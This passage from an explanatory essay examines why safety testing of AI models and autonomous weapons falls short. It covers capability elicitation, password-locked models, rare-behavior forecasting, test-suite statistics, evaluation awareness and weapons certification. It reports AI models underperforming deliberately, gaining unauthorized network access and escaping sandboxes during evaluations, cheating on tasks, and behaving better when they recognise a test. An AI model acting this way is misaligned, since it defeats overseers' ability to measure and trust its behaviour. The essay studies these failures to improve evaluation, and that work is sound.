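Even 38.3% was far below what the model could do. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the test's public games. With the new software, it scored 95.35% without retraining. When a game went badly, the researchers ran it again with more computation and counted the higher score. This is a reasonable way to find out what one model can do, though it would be an unfair way to compare two models.

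OpenAI had an unusually good reason to suspect that the first score was wrong. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten a Pokémon game, so a poor result on small puzzles looked suspicious. Evaluators who expect a model to fail have no such reason to look again. If they think it's too weak to design a pathogen, for example, they will take a low score as confirmation.

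Extra computation and further training have raised scores much more widely. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining the model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power as it works toward an answer. In the year before their report, extra computation produced particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. An evaluation done before such a change still gives a valid lower bound on what the model can do, but that bound may be very loose.

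A safety evaluation should include a model's tools, even if the software deserves the credit for these gains, because a criminal would have tools too. The question of credit does matter for comparing models. ARC Prize tested another harness, in which GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, and attributes the results to the model and its tools together. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols.

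The objection is stronger when the tools could do the task by themselves. If a harness includes a database that contains the answer, a success is weak evidence of the model's ability. Evaluators can check for this with an uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with the AI system than without it. If people do just as well with the database alone, the model isn't adding anything.

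### Models with a known hidden ability

When elicitation fails, evaluators can't tell from that alone whether the model lacks the ability or the method was too weak. They can test the method on a model they know has a hidden ability, much as testers plant faults in a copy of the munition's policy.

Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created language models of this kind by training them to use certain abilities only when the request contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The experimenter could therefore measure a model's true ability with the password, then try to recover that ability without the password.

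Suppose a locked model solves 60% of a set of programming problems with the password and 10% without it. An elicitation method that brings it to 55% without the password has recovered

(55 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 90%

of the hidden ability. An evaluator could not calculate this percentage for an ordinary model, because nobody knows its true ability.

Roger tested further training as an elicitation method and found that a few high-quality demonstrations of a task were often enough to recover the ability fully. Training a model on one locked ability could also unlock others, even those behind different passwords. This suggests that evaluators may be able to find an ability they had not thought to demonstrate. But the abilities had all been hidden by the same kind of training, which may be why they came back together. An ability that is hard to elicit for some other reason might not return so easily.

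The method may also be unreliable without good demonstrations. Roger's example was a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of the people who would write the demonstrations. In 2024, this was mostly a concern about the future. Since then, models have solved mathematical problems that no human had been able to solve, so nobody could have written demonstrations of those solutions beforehand.

A year after the experiments, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) still listed reliable elicitation as a subject for further research and called for efficient ways to infer that a model has rare or suppressed abilities difficult to elicit in a laboratory. Models can also underperform deliberately, a concern Mowshowitz (2026) raises about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

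### What two international reports conclude

*The Singapore Consensus* came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from leading AI companies. In it, Song and colleagues conclude that existing tests cannot rule out that a system has a particular harmful ability or behavior. They point out that people often discover unexpected abilities only after a system is in use. For example, people discovered only after one system's release that it consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

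Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their 2026 report, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They report that several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Although the tests had not shown that the models could give such help, the companies responded to the uncertainty by adding safeguards before releasing the models.

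According to the same report, it has also become harder to test models reliably before release, partly because they more often distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected.

Bengio and colleagues also warn against concluding that risks are low because red-teaming found none. In red-teaming, a group of people or automated systems searches a model for weaknesses. The results can change significantly depending on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack there are, and which tools the model can use. A report that a red team found nothing is hard to interpret unless it includes these details.

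### Leaving a safety margin

Evaluators could reply that they don't need to know a model's exact capability, because they can leave a safety margin above the measured level. If they judge that a model able to score 60% on some test would be dangerous, they could approve only models that score below 40%, leaving 20 percentage points for anything their methods missed.

In general, if T is the dangerous level, s is the best measured score and m is the margin, the rule is to approve the model only if

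s + m < T

The rule is safe if the elicitation gap, the capability minus the measured score, is at most m. The evaluators therefore need an upper limit on the gap, and they can't get it from s. Similarly, the engineers in the village example needed a limit on how fast the safety score could change between tested winds, and had to get it from aerodynamics.

Evaluators have no comparable theory for AI models, so they would probably have to rely on past gaps. Those on ARC-AGI-3 vary widely:

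| Model | Standard score | Best reported score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.33% | 95.35% | 82.0 |

A margin of 40 points would have covered both versions of Astra but not Gemini or GPT-5.6 Sol. These gaps may be unusually large, since the games depend heavily on information from earlier moves and the standard harness discards much of it. A careful evaluator would also try several harnesses before setting a margin, which should shrink the remaining gap. But the best reported scores are only lower bounds on what the models can do, so the true gaps could be larger than the table shows. The exception is GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached the top of the scale.

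The margin also has to last as long as people use the model. If a company offers the model only through its own servers, it can repeat the evaluation when better methods appear and withdraw the model if necessary. If it has published the model's parameters, it can't take the copies back, and anyone with a copy can keep improving the harness or training the model further, so a margin that was adequate at release may be too small a year later.

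Large margins also lead evaluators to reject models that aren't dangerous. With a danger level of 60% and a margin of 50 points, evaluators would reject every model that scored 10% or more, including many that could never reach 60%. Song and colleagues expect better measurement to reduce the need for large margins. For now, someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate developers' decisions about this before they release a model.

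Margins are still useful because a model that scores 5% after months of well-funded elicitation is less likely to be dangerous than one that scores 55%. Evaluators should state the largest gap they have allowed for and why they think it is large enough.

### How weapons differ

Enemies and unfamiliar battlefields can bring out unexpected behavior in a weapon, much as a new harness can in an AI model. The Patriot's clock error became dangerous only when a crew left the computer running for far longer than its designers expected. An enemy radar crew could discover that the munition favors emitters that fall silent, even if the developers never tried switching one off. In both cases, people outside the testing program use or provoke the system in a way the testers missed. They may also have more time than the testers and a stronger reason to keep trying.

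However, a weapon can usually do far fewer things. The munition can turn, climb, dive, arm its warhead and disarm it. At 50 meters per second, it can fly 90 kilometers in half an hour in still air, and a steady tailwind of 10 meters per second would add 18 kilometers. If it carries only enough fuel for that flight, it can't strike a hospital 150 kilometers from its launch point in those conditions. Engineers can calculate this limit from its speed and fuel without running any simulations.

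An AI model produces text, images or commands to other software, and the effects depend on what people and machines do with that output. The same model can write a poem, a plan for a burglary or a program that attacks a power station. Its developers can restrict who uses it and which tools it can control, but there is no physical limit, like the munition's fuel tank, on what its answers could help someone do. Anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can also retrain it, whereas an enemy trying to exploit the munition usually has to work with the policy its owners installed.

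These physical limits would still apply to a weapon that used a general-purpose AI model to choose its targets, as long as the model could act only through that weapon. If the model could also send messages or give orders to other weapons, the fuel and warhead of one aircraft would no longer limit the harm it could do.

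## The same limit in testing how AI models tend to behave

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might still refuse whenever anyone asks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish a model's capabilities (the tasks it would usually succeed at if it tried) from its propensities (how it tends to behave). To measure propensity, evaluators place a model in many invented situations and count how often it acts harmfully. For example, a model keeping a company's accounts might find an easy way to hide a loss. If it hides the loss in 14 of 2,000 such tests, its measured rate is 0.7%.

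Tests of the munition are propensity evaluations in this sense, because the testers already know it can dive on a weather radar and want to find out whether it will.

A model may behave better or worse in tests than in real use, so a measurement of how it tends to behave can be wrong in either direction. Weak elicitation in a capability test, by contrast, can only make a model look less capable than it is.

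### Thousands of tests and billions of uses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that evaluators typically test a model with hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. A test of 5,000 conversations has a 99.5% chance of missing the behavior, but a billion conversations would include about 1,000 cases. Even if all 5,000 test conversations are clean, the zero-failure bound allows a rate as high as 6 in 10,000, or 600,000 cases in a billion conversations.

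Some serious incidents are rarer still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four serious incidents, all of which the company already knew about. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including even one of them.

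All four incidents, however, occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic had found three earlier by searching only 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a connection was possible. It missed the fourth because the search left out some transcripts in which the models were also connected, just as a search for the munition's failures could overlook every riverboat.

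Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. The company said recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues developed a way to predict behaviors that are too rare to appear in a small test. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so it might refuse 999 times and give a harmful answer on the thousandth. A question's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the harmful behavior. Two questions that a model has always refused can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

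Researchers can often calculate these probabilities without waiting for the model to produce a harmful answer. A language model computes a probability for each word it might write next, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of that answer.

The more questions people ask, the higher the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that it often rises in a regular way. If p is the highest probability among n questions, then roughly

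−log p = C / n^k

where C and k are constants that depend on the model and the behavior. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The tenfold increase in questions has halved the number of zeros from eight to four. By the formula, each further tenfold increase will halve it again, so the highest probability will be about 1 in 100 among 10,000 questions and 1 in 10 among 100,000.

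One batch of 1,000 questions is enough for a forecast. The tenth-highest probability in the batch is roughly the highest to expect among 100 questions, and the top probability is roughly the highest to expect among 1,000. Jones and colleagues fit the formula to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

In a test of this method, a model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When 900 questions were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they could lead a developer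 to release an unsafe model.

The forecast uses how close each passing test came to failing, which the zero-failure bound does not use, but it must assume that the rarest questions continue the pattern of the ten riskiest in the test. Jones and colleagues checked this over increases of at most a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test questions to a billion uses would be a millionfold increase. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may change their questions in response to the model's answers.

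The munition's testers could try something similar with the software's confidence that a wrong emitter is a target. If the highest confidence rises steadily as they run more scenarios, they could estimate how many patrols it would take to reach 90%, the level at which the munition dives. But this would give no warning of a fault that triggers abruptly, because such a fault produces no near misses.

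### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur approaches the problem by comparing two possible harm rates. Suppose an official thinks a model gives harmful answers either to a share p of prompts or to half that share. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on n prompts is

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

This ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. The official should multiply the odds of the higher rate by it. With 520 prompts and a p of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77. If the official had thought the two rates equally likely, the probability of the higher one should fall only from 50% to 44%. With a p of 1%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability falls to 7%.

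The table shows the probability the official should assign to the higher rate after seeing exactly one harmful answer in 520, again starting from 50%.

| Higher rate (the lower is half of this) | After a clean result | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.133% | 41% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

At a rate of about 1.33 in 1,000, which Kaur calls the crossing rate, a clean result and one harmful answer shift the official's view equally far in opposite directions. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence, and below it, the harmful answer is. When the lower rate is half the higher one, the crossing rate is about 0.69/n, so it falls as the test gets larger.

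In the top two rows, the official becomes *less* worried after seeing a harmful answer, because a single harmful answer in 520 prompts fits a 0.5% rate better than a 1% rate. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers, and one with a 0.5% rate would give two or three.

Passing tests can therefore be very useful, despite the limit Dijkstra described in his remark about bugs. Suppose developers initially think the munition is equally likely to have a wrongful-attack rate of one patrol in 1,000 or one in 2,000. After 10,000 independent clean runs, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to less than 1%.

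However, the result doesn't support the claim that there is "none to fear". Kaur compares two rates that are both above zero, so even overwhelming evidence for the lower one still implies some harm. One reproduced example is enough to show that a model can give a harmful answer, but a test that finds none is almost no evidence that it can't.

### The size of current tests

Kaur also examined whether eight widely used test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each, are large enough. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts would have less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts, meaning that it gives no harmful answers. Seven of the eight suites are at least that large. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, which is more than any of the suites has. A model with that rate would have a 59% chance of passing AdvBench, one of the best-known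 suites, which has 520 prompts.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. Evaluators would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% in the old model to 0.5% in the new one. The audit uses only the suites' sizes and assumed harm rates, not measured ones. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers directly. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and the other is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

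A skilled red team can sometimes provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose the team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Matching that evidence at a harm rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. Evaluators can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by testing the red team on a model they know is unsafe, as the munition's testers do with planted faults. They also need the rate for acceptable models, which Kaur considers harder to estimate.

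### Independent trials and representative prompts

These calculations assume that each prompt is a separate trial. Test suites often contain many versions of the same request, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of separate trials would, as with the munition's 400 scenario templates. A red team that sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run only one trial.

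Published results often leave out what readers need to make a correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The evaluators collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but the report doesn't give the number that scored as more harmful. Readers can therefore estimate what share of prompts can produce a harmful response, but not what share of responses are harmful, which is what matters to users.

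The calculations also apply to real use only if the prompts resemble it. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. The suites' designers meant them to resemble attacks rather than ordinary conversations, so this result doesn't show that the suites are bad. To check whether the prompts resemble real attacks, researchers would need a large public collection of such attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

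### Asking a model what it would do

Many propensity tests resemble questionnaires. They describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do, often with a list of possible answers. In one test, the model is given the role of a babysitter who can either expose the child to a potentially lethal substance or keep the child safe and entertained. The right answer may be weak evidence of how the model would act with access to a computer.

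Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers are unlikely to reflect how AI agents behave. These agents are language models connected to software that lets them act. The paper compares two versions of a situation in which a company plans to replace the model. The questionnaire states the plan and asks whether the model would act to prevent it. A real agent would receive a stream of office messages about lunch, fire safety and research papers, with the replacement mentioned in one cheerful email. It would have to notice the email and work out what it meant, and nobody would ask it to choose between two answers.

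Evaluators who use a questionnaire to draw conclusions about agents have to assume that a model's answers match its actions once it has tools, and that its behavior in some situations carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence against the first assumption is preliminary. Jones and colleagues attach a similar caveat to some of their forecasts, which used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power.

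A list of answers also contains only actions its author thought of, so it is especially poor at revealing unanticipated behavior. The independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 acted in ways OpenAI's evaluators had not planned for.

### When a model recognizes a test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters only if the model then behaves differently. In its written guidelines for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

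Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrates the problem. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it showed a lower tendency to escape when tested in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep software away from other systems. But it was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety.

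Counting how often a model says it suspects a test can miss some awareness because, as Anthropic noted in its system card for the earlier Mythos 5, models do not always put that awareness into words. For Mythos 5.2, the company also examined the model's internal activity during test conversations. In 43% of them, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. These numbers come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In that critique, cheema finds the card's wording confusing and objects that it gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior.

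The size of that effect determines how much the low misconduct rates are worth. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of tests, recognizes a share a of them, and always behaves well in those. Its rate in the tests it doesn't recognize is then

3% / (1 − a)

If the model recognizes 43% of the tests, this rate is about 5%, which is close to the original figure. If it recognizes 90%, the rate is 30%. If it recognizes every test and behaves well in them, evaluators will measure a rate of zero, however often it misbehaves elsewhere. More tests of the same kind won't help, because they all measure how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

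Evaluators can estimate the effect by running the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, using a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and its author calls the findings very tentative. But if the difference between the models holds more widely, evaluators can't assume that a correction measured on one model will work for the next.

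A model that thinks it is being tested could also look worse than it is, because it may take risks that it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to real systems.

Low measured rates are still some evidence of low risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low. Anthropic says in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its assessment is limited, partly because evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and because propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

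### A policy that can tell a simulator from a battlefield

The munition's behavior can depend on whether it is being tested, even though nothing in its policy represents the concept of a test. Suppose that in the simulator, weather radars send pulses at perfectly regular intervals, while the intervals between air-defense radars' pulses vary slightly. Training could produce a policy that ignores any emitter with perfectly regular pulses. In simulation, the munition would never attack a weather radar. But the timing of real weather radars' pulses would also vary slightly, so the munition might attack them.

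As with a model that recognizes every test, all the runs contain a cue that is absent in real use, and the good behavior depends on it. A million clean runs would then show only that the munition spares weather radars with perfectly regular pulses.

Weapons engineers have an easier problem to fix, though. Once they know about the pulses, they can add realistic variation to the simulator and retrain the policy. A general-purpose model can draw on what it has learned about how people write tests, so removing one clue may leave many others. As cheema notes, evaluation awareness has increased as models have become more capable. A weapon that used such a model to choose its targets could have both problems.

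Engineers can also look for cues they don't know about. They mix equal amounts of sensor data from real and simulated flights and train a separate program to tell them apart. If the program is right on a share A of new examples, then d, the total variation distance between simulation and real use, is at least

2A − 1

If a program is right 90% of the time, d is at least 80%, so the munition's policy could in principle detect the difference too. If d were only 1%, the best possible program would be right 50.5% of the time. But a program that does no better than guessing doesn't prove that d is small, because a better program might find a difference that the first one missed.

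## What a weapons review can certify and who answers for the rest

Whatever tests the developers run on the munition, they eventually have to put their findings into words for the officials and lawyers who decide whether to field it.

### A claim that testing can support

Testing can support a claim, at a stated confidence level, that a specific software version exhibits defined kinds of behavior below a stated rate in specified operating conditions. That claim depends on an estimate of simulator error.

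Suppose the developers complete 864 million clean simulated patrols, a day's work for the fast simulator. They also fly 300 live patrols, which all match their simulations. They have reason to believe that no situation is more than 1,000 times as common in real use as in the simulator. The claim then depends on two estimates, one of the failure rate in simulation and one of the simulator's error. To be 95% confident in both together, the developers can require 97.5% for each, which raises the 3 in the zero-failure bound to 3.7. The highest failure rate left open is

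3.7 × 1,000 / 864,000,000 + 3.7 / 300 ≈ 0.0004% + 1.2%

The developers can now fill in the claim:

| Part of the claim | Entry for the munition |
|---|---|
| Software version | Version 7 of the policy, on the flight computer it will use in service |
| Operating conditions | Farmland, wind up to 12 meters per second, half-hour patrols, radar crews using tactics known this month |
| Behavior | Dives on anything other than an air-defense radar |
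| Rate | At most 1.2% of flights |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Simulator error | Misses or distorts at most 1.2% of flights, if the 300 live flights resemble wartime ones |

Almost all of the 1.2% comes from the small number of live flights. 300 live flights without a wrongful attack would support a limit of 1% by themselves, so the simulated patrols have not improved the guarantee. The patrols are still worth running because they expose faults that developers can fix and include scenes that testers cannot stage on a range.

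The limit would fall to about 25 wrongful attacks per 100,000 flights if reviewers also accepted that the munition attacks wrongly on at most one in 50 of the flights the simulator gets wrong. The developers should then list that assumption with the other entries.

The statement "no unintended engagements will occur" covers every software version, every place and every kind of unintended attack, and it puts the rate at zero. A commander can do little with it except believe or disbelieve it. With the narrower claim, a commander who plans to launch 40 munitions knows to allow for an average of up to 0.5 wrongful attacks in total, and can decide whether the radars are worth that risk.

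Lawyers should read the behavior entry with particular care, because the 1.2% does not cover other behaviors, such as circling low over a hospital. For a few behaviors, reviewers can certify more than a rate. If runtime assurance enforces the patrol boundary, for example, they can state that the munition will not strike outside it, provided that the mechanism works and its assumptions hold.

Article 36 sets no pass mark, so officials also have to decide whether 1.2% is low enough.

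### Assurance cases

Different teams supply the entries in such a claim, drawing on different kinds of evidence. An assurance case is a structured argument that links this evidence to a claim about the system, such as that it is safe enough for a stated use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide it into a claim that is either true or false, a set of trusted facts that serve as evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

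For the munition, the main claim would be the one in the table. It holds only if four smaller claims are true: the failure rate in simulation is low, the simulator is accurate enough, crews stay within the operating conditions, and every fielded copy runs version 7. The evidence for the last claim might be a digital fingerprint that each launcher checks before firing.

The Department of Defense also recommends recording "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false, along with the answer to each. For example, a reviewer might notice that all 300 live flights took place in summer, although the operating conditions do not exclude snow. The developers could fly again in winter, exclude snow from the operating conditions, or explain why snow makes no difference.

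This kind of organized search can find problems that mandatory safety reviews miss. The department's guidebook describes a team that examined how unsafe commands could arise in an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory reviews and was close to its test flights. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures.

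A good assurance case takes a lot of time to write and maintain, and it's hard to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. If reviewers are 95% confident in each of the munition's four smaller claims, their confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

A safety case can also go out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume precise specifications and predictable components, while developers discover much of what an AI system does only after training it. An outside supplier may also change a model after its approval. The researchers recommend updating the case continuously, which would be difficult for military staff during a war.

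Officials can also mistake completed safety paperwork for evidence that a system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe. He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

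### Approving a weapon in steps

In task-based certification, which the Department of Defense recommends, reviewers approve an autonomous system for one task at a time instead of approving everything it might do at once. Armed forces certify people in much the same way during training. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, a 2023 paper on military ethics, quotes a similar proposal that compares these systems to medical residents, who gradually take on riskier work without supervision.

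The munition might start without a warhead, only finding radars and reporting their positions. Reviewers could then let it attack radars on ships far from civilian traffic, and only later those on farmland. Each step would need its own claim and tests. The Department of Defense acknowledges that realistic scenarios for each task take time to develop and that judging the results can be subjective. In war, the greater drawback is that a commander may urgently need the munition for a task that reviewers have not yet approved.

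Reviewers can also restrict the operating conditions. If the simulator represents weather radars badly, they could forbid launches within 20 kilometers of one. This removes some of the flights the simulator gets wrong, so it can lower the certified rate without new tests. But an enemy who learns of the rule can park air-defense radars next to weather radars.

Commanders may also use a weapon outside its approved conditions. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb built to destroy stationary targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they developed new techniques for using it. Human crews could adapt as they went along, but an autonomous munition's policy may not detect that the weapon is being used outside its approved conditions.

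With staged fielding, commanders use a few weapons first and more only if those behave well. Suppose a munition's true rate of wrongful attacks is one in 500, and commanders expect to launch 10,000. Launching them all at once would cause about 20 wrongful attacks. If commanders instead launch 100, review the results, and then launch 1,000 more, these 1,100 flights would cause about two wrongful attacks on average, with an 89% chance of at least one. Commanders could then stop before launching the rest.

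If all 1,100 flights go well, the zero-failure bound falls to about 0.3%. This evidence is especially valuable because it comes from real use, so it needs no allowance for simulator error. But staged fielding delays the weapon's full benefit, perhaps by months, and gives the enemy time to study the first 100 munitions.

### Monitoring and retesting

Staged fielding works only if someone finds out what each munition hit. If commanders learn of only one wrongful attack in four, the chance that they discover the problem in the first 1,100 flights falls from 89% to 42%. The 0.3% bound also no longer holds, because a flight with no reported wrongful attack may still have had one.

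The munition could send back video during its dive, but an enemy can jam the signal or use it to locate the munition. Drones could photograph the site afterward, though they would be unavailable for other work and might be shot down. The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after they enter service, because many serious failures are too rare to appear earlier. It recommends continuous monitoring and red teams that try to make the fielded system fail. It also warns that this work takes people and money for as long as the system is in use, can disrupt operations, and creates data that someone has to protect.

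The certificate for the munition applies only to version 7. After retraining the policy, the developers would need another month for 300 new live flights. An enemy who changes tactics every two weeks would do so again before those flights were finished. The developers could reuse the old live flights as evidence about the simulator, but the new policy may fly in ways the old one never did, including ways that exploit the simulator's errors.

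Developers can avoid some of this work through code isolation, the separation of safety-critical software from the rest. A change to the munition's maintenance display would then need only limited tests, because it could not affect the arming circuit. Code isolation doesn't help with the policy that selects targets, since every change to that policy is safety-critical.

Commanders will sometimes have good reason to skip a retest, for example when the old version has a known fault that is killing people. They could then issue the update with a weaker certificate, one that states a higher rate or covers a smaller patrol area, instead of pretending that the old certificate still applies.

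### The people who check the claim

The developers benefit from a favorable certificate, so someone independent needs to question their entries. In the United States, the Pentagon's operational test office does much of this work. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam.

Hegseth ordered the office's reorganization on May 27, 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he said the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. Former senior defense officials told the magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight.

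GAO reported on the effects in June 2026. It found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The office's action officers said the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office (2026) gives more of GAO's figures:

| | Before the order | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
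| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapon programs on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programs per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The last row follows from the other two and is only a rough measure of workload, because the posts include administrative staff but not military officers. GAO also found that several factors contributed to the shorter list.

The order ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the office's raw test data, so the remaining officers had no access to the central data for about two months.

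The office might not oversee a small munition at all. The Pentagon has a faster route for some prototypes and urgent weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on this route. Officers told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee such programs.

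Outsiders can also check less now. The office had removed its annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked for the reports to be restored, noting that all of them were unclassified.

In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for improving the Pentagon's test policies, such as involving testers earlier. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter, the department had addressed none of the 13 by August 12, 2026.

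### Soldiers and ordinary weapons

Armies send 19-year-olds into combat after a few months of training, without first putting them through every possible situation. Testers also try conventional weapons in only a fraction of the settings where they might operate, as *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* acknowledges. The paper suggests that states may have to accept some risk of failure from AI-enabled weapons and focus on ensuring that failures do little harm.

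Keeping a weapon out of service can also harm civilians, because commanders will use something else. Suppose artillery fire at the same radars hits civilians by mistake on 2% of missions. The munition's certified limit is 1.2%, so within its tested conditions it would be the better choice even if its true rate were that high. An official who rejected it because its tests were incomplete would probably cause more wrongful attacks.

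This is a good argument against demanding a rate of zero, but it depends on figures that are rarely available. The Department of Defense suggests judging autonomous systems against the standards that human operators must meet, but acknowledges that relevant standards may not exist.

Tests of people also reveal more than tests of a learned policy. An officer who watches a recruit handle ten checkpoints can draw on a lifetime of experience with other people, and doesn't need to check whether the recruit will shoot at anything that suddenly goes quiet. Scherer (2016) gives an invented example of the difference in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*. A weapon learns in one war that snipers often use a certain kind of house. In another war, it fires at such a house and kills ten civilians. Soldiers in the area would have known that the house was a poor position for a sniper, because glare from a nearby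 glass building made it hard to see the street.

Shared software makes the comparison even less favorable. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each make one decision a night, and each has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, independent of the others. About ten of them make a fatal mistake on a typical night, and more than 20 do so on fewer than one night in 500. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a policy all fail in certain conditions, which occur on one night in 100, and never fail otherwise. The average is still ten mistakes a night, but 99 nights in 100 have none and the other has 1,000.

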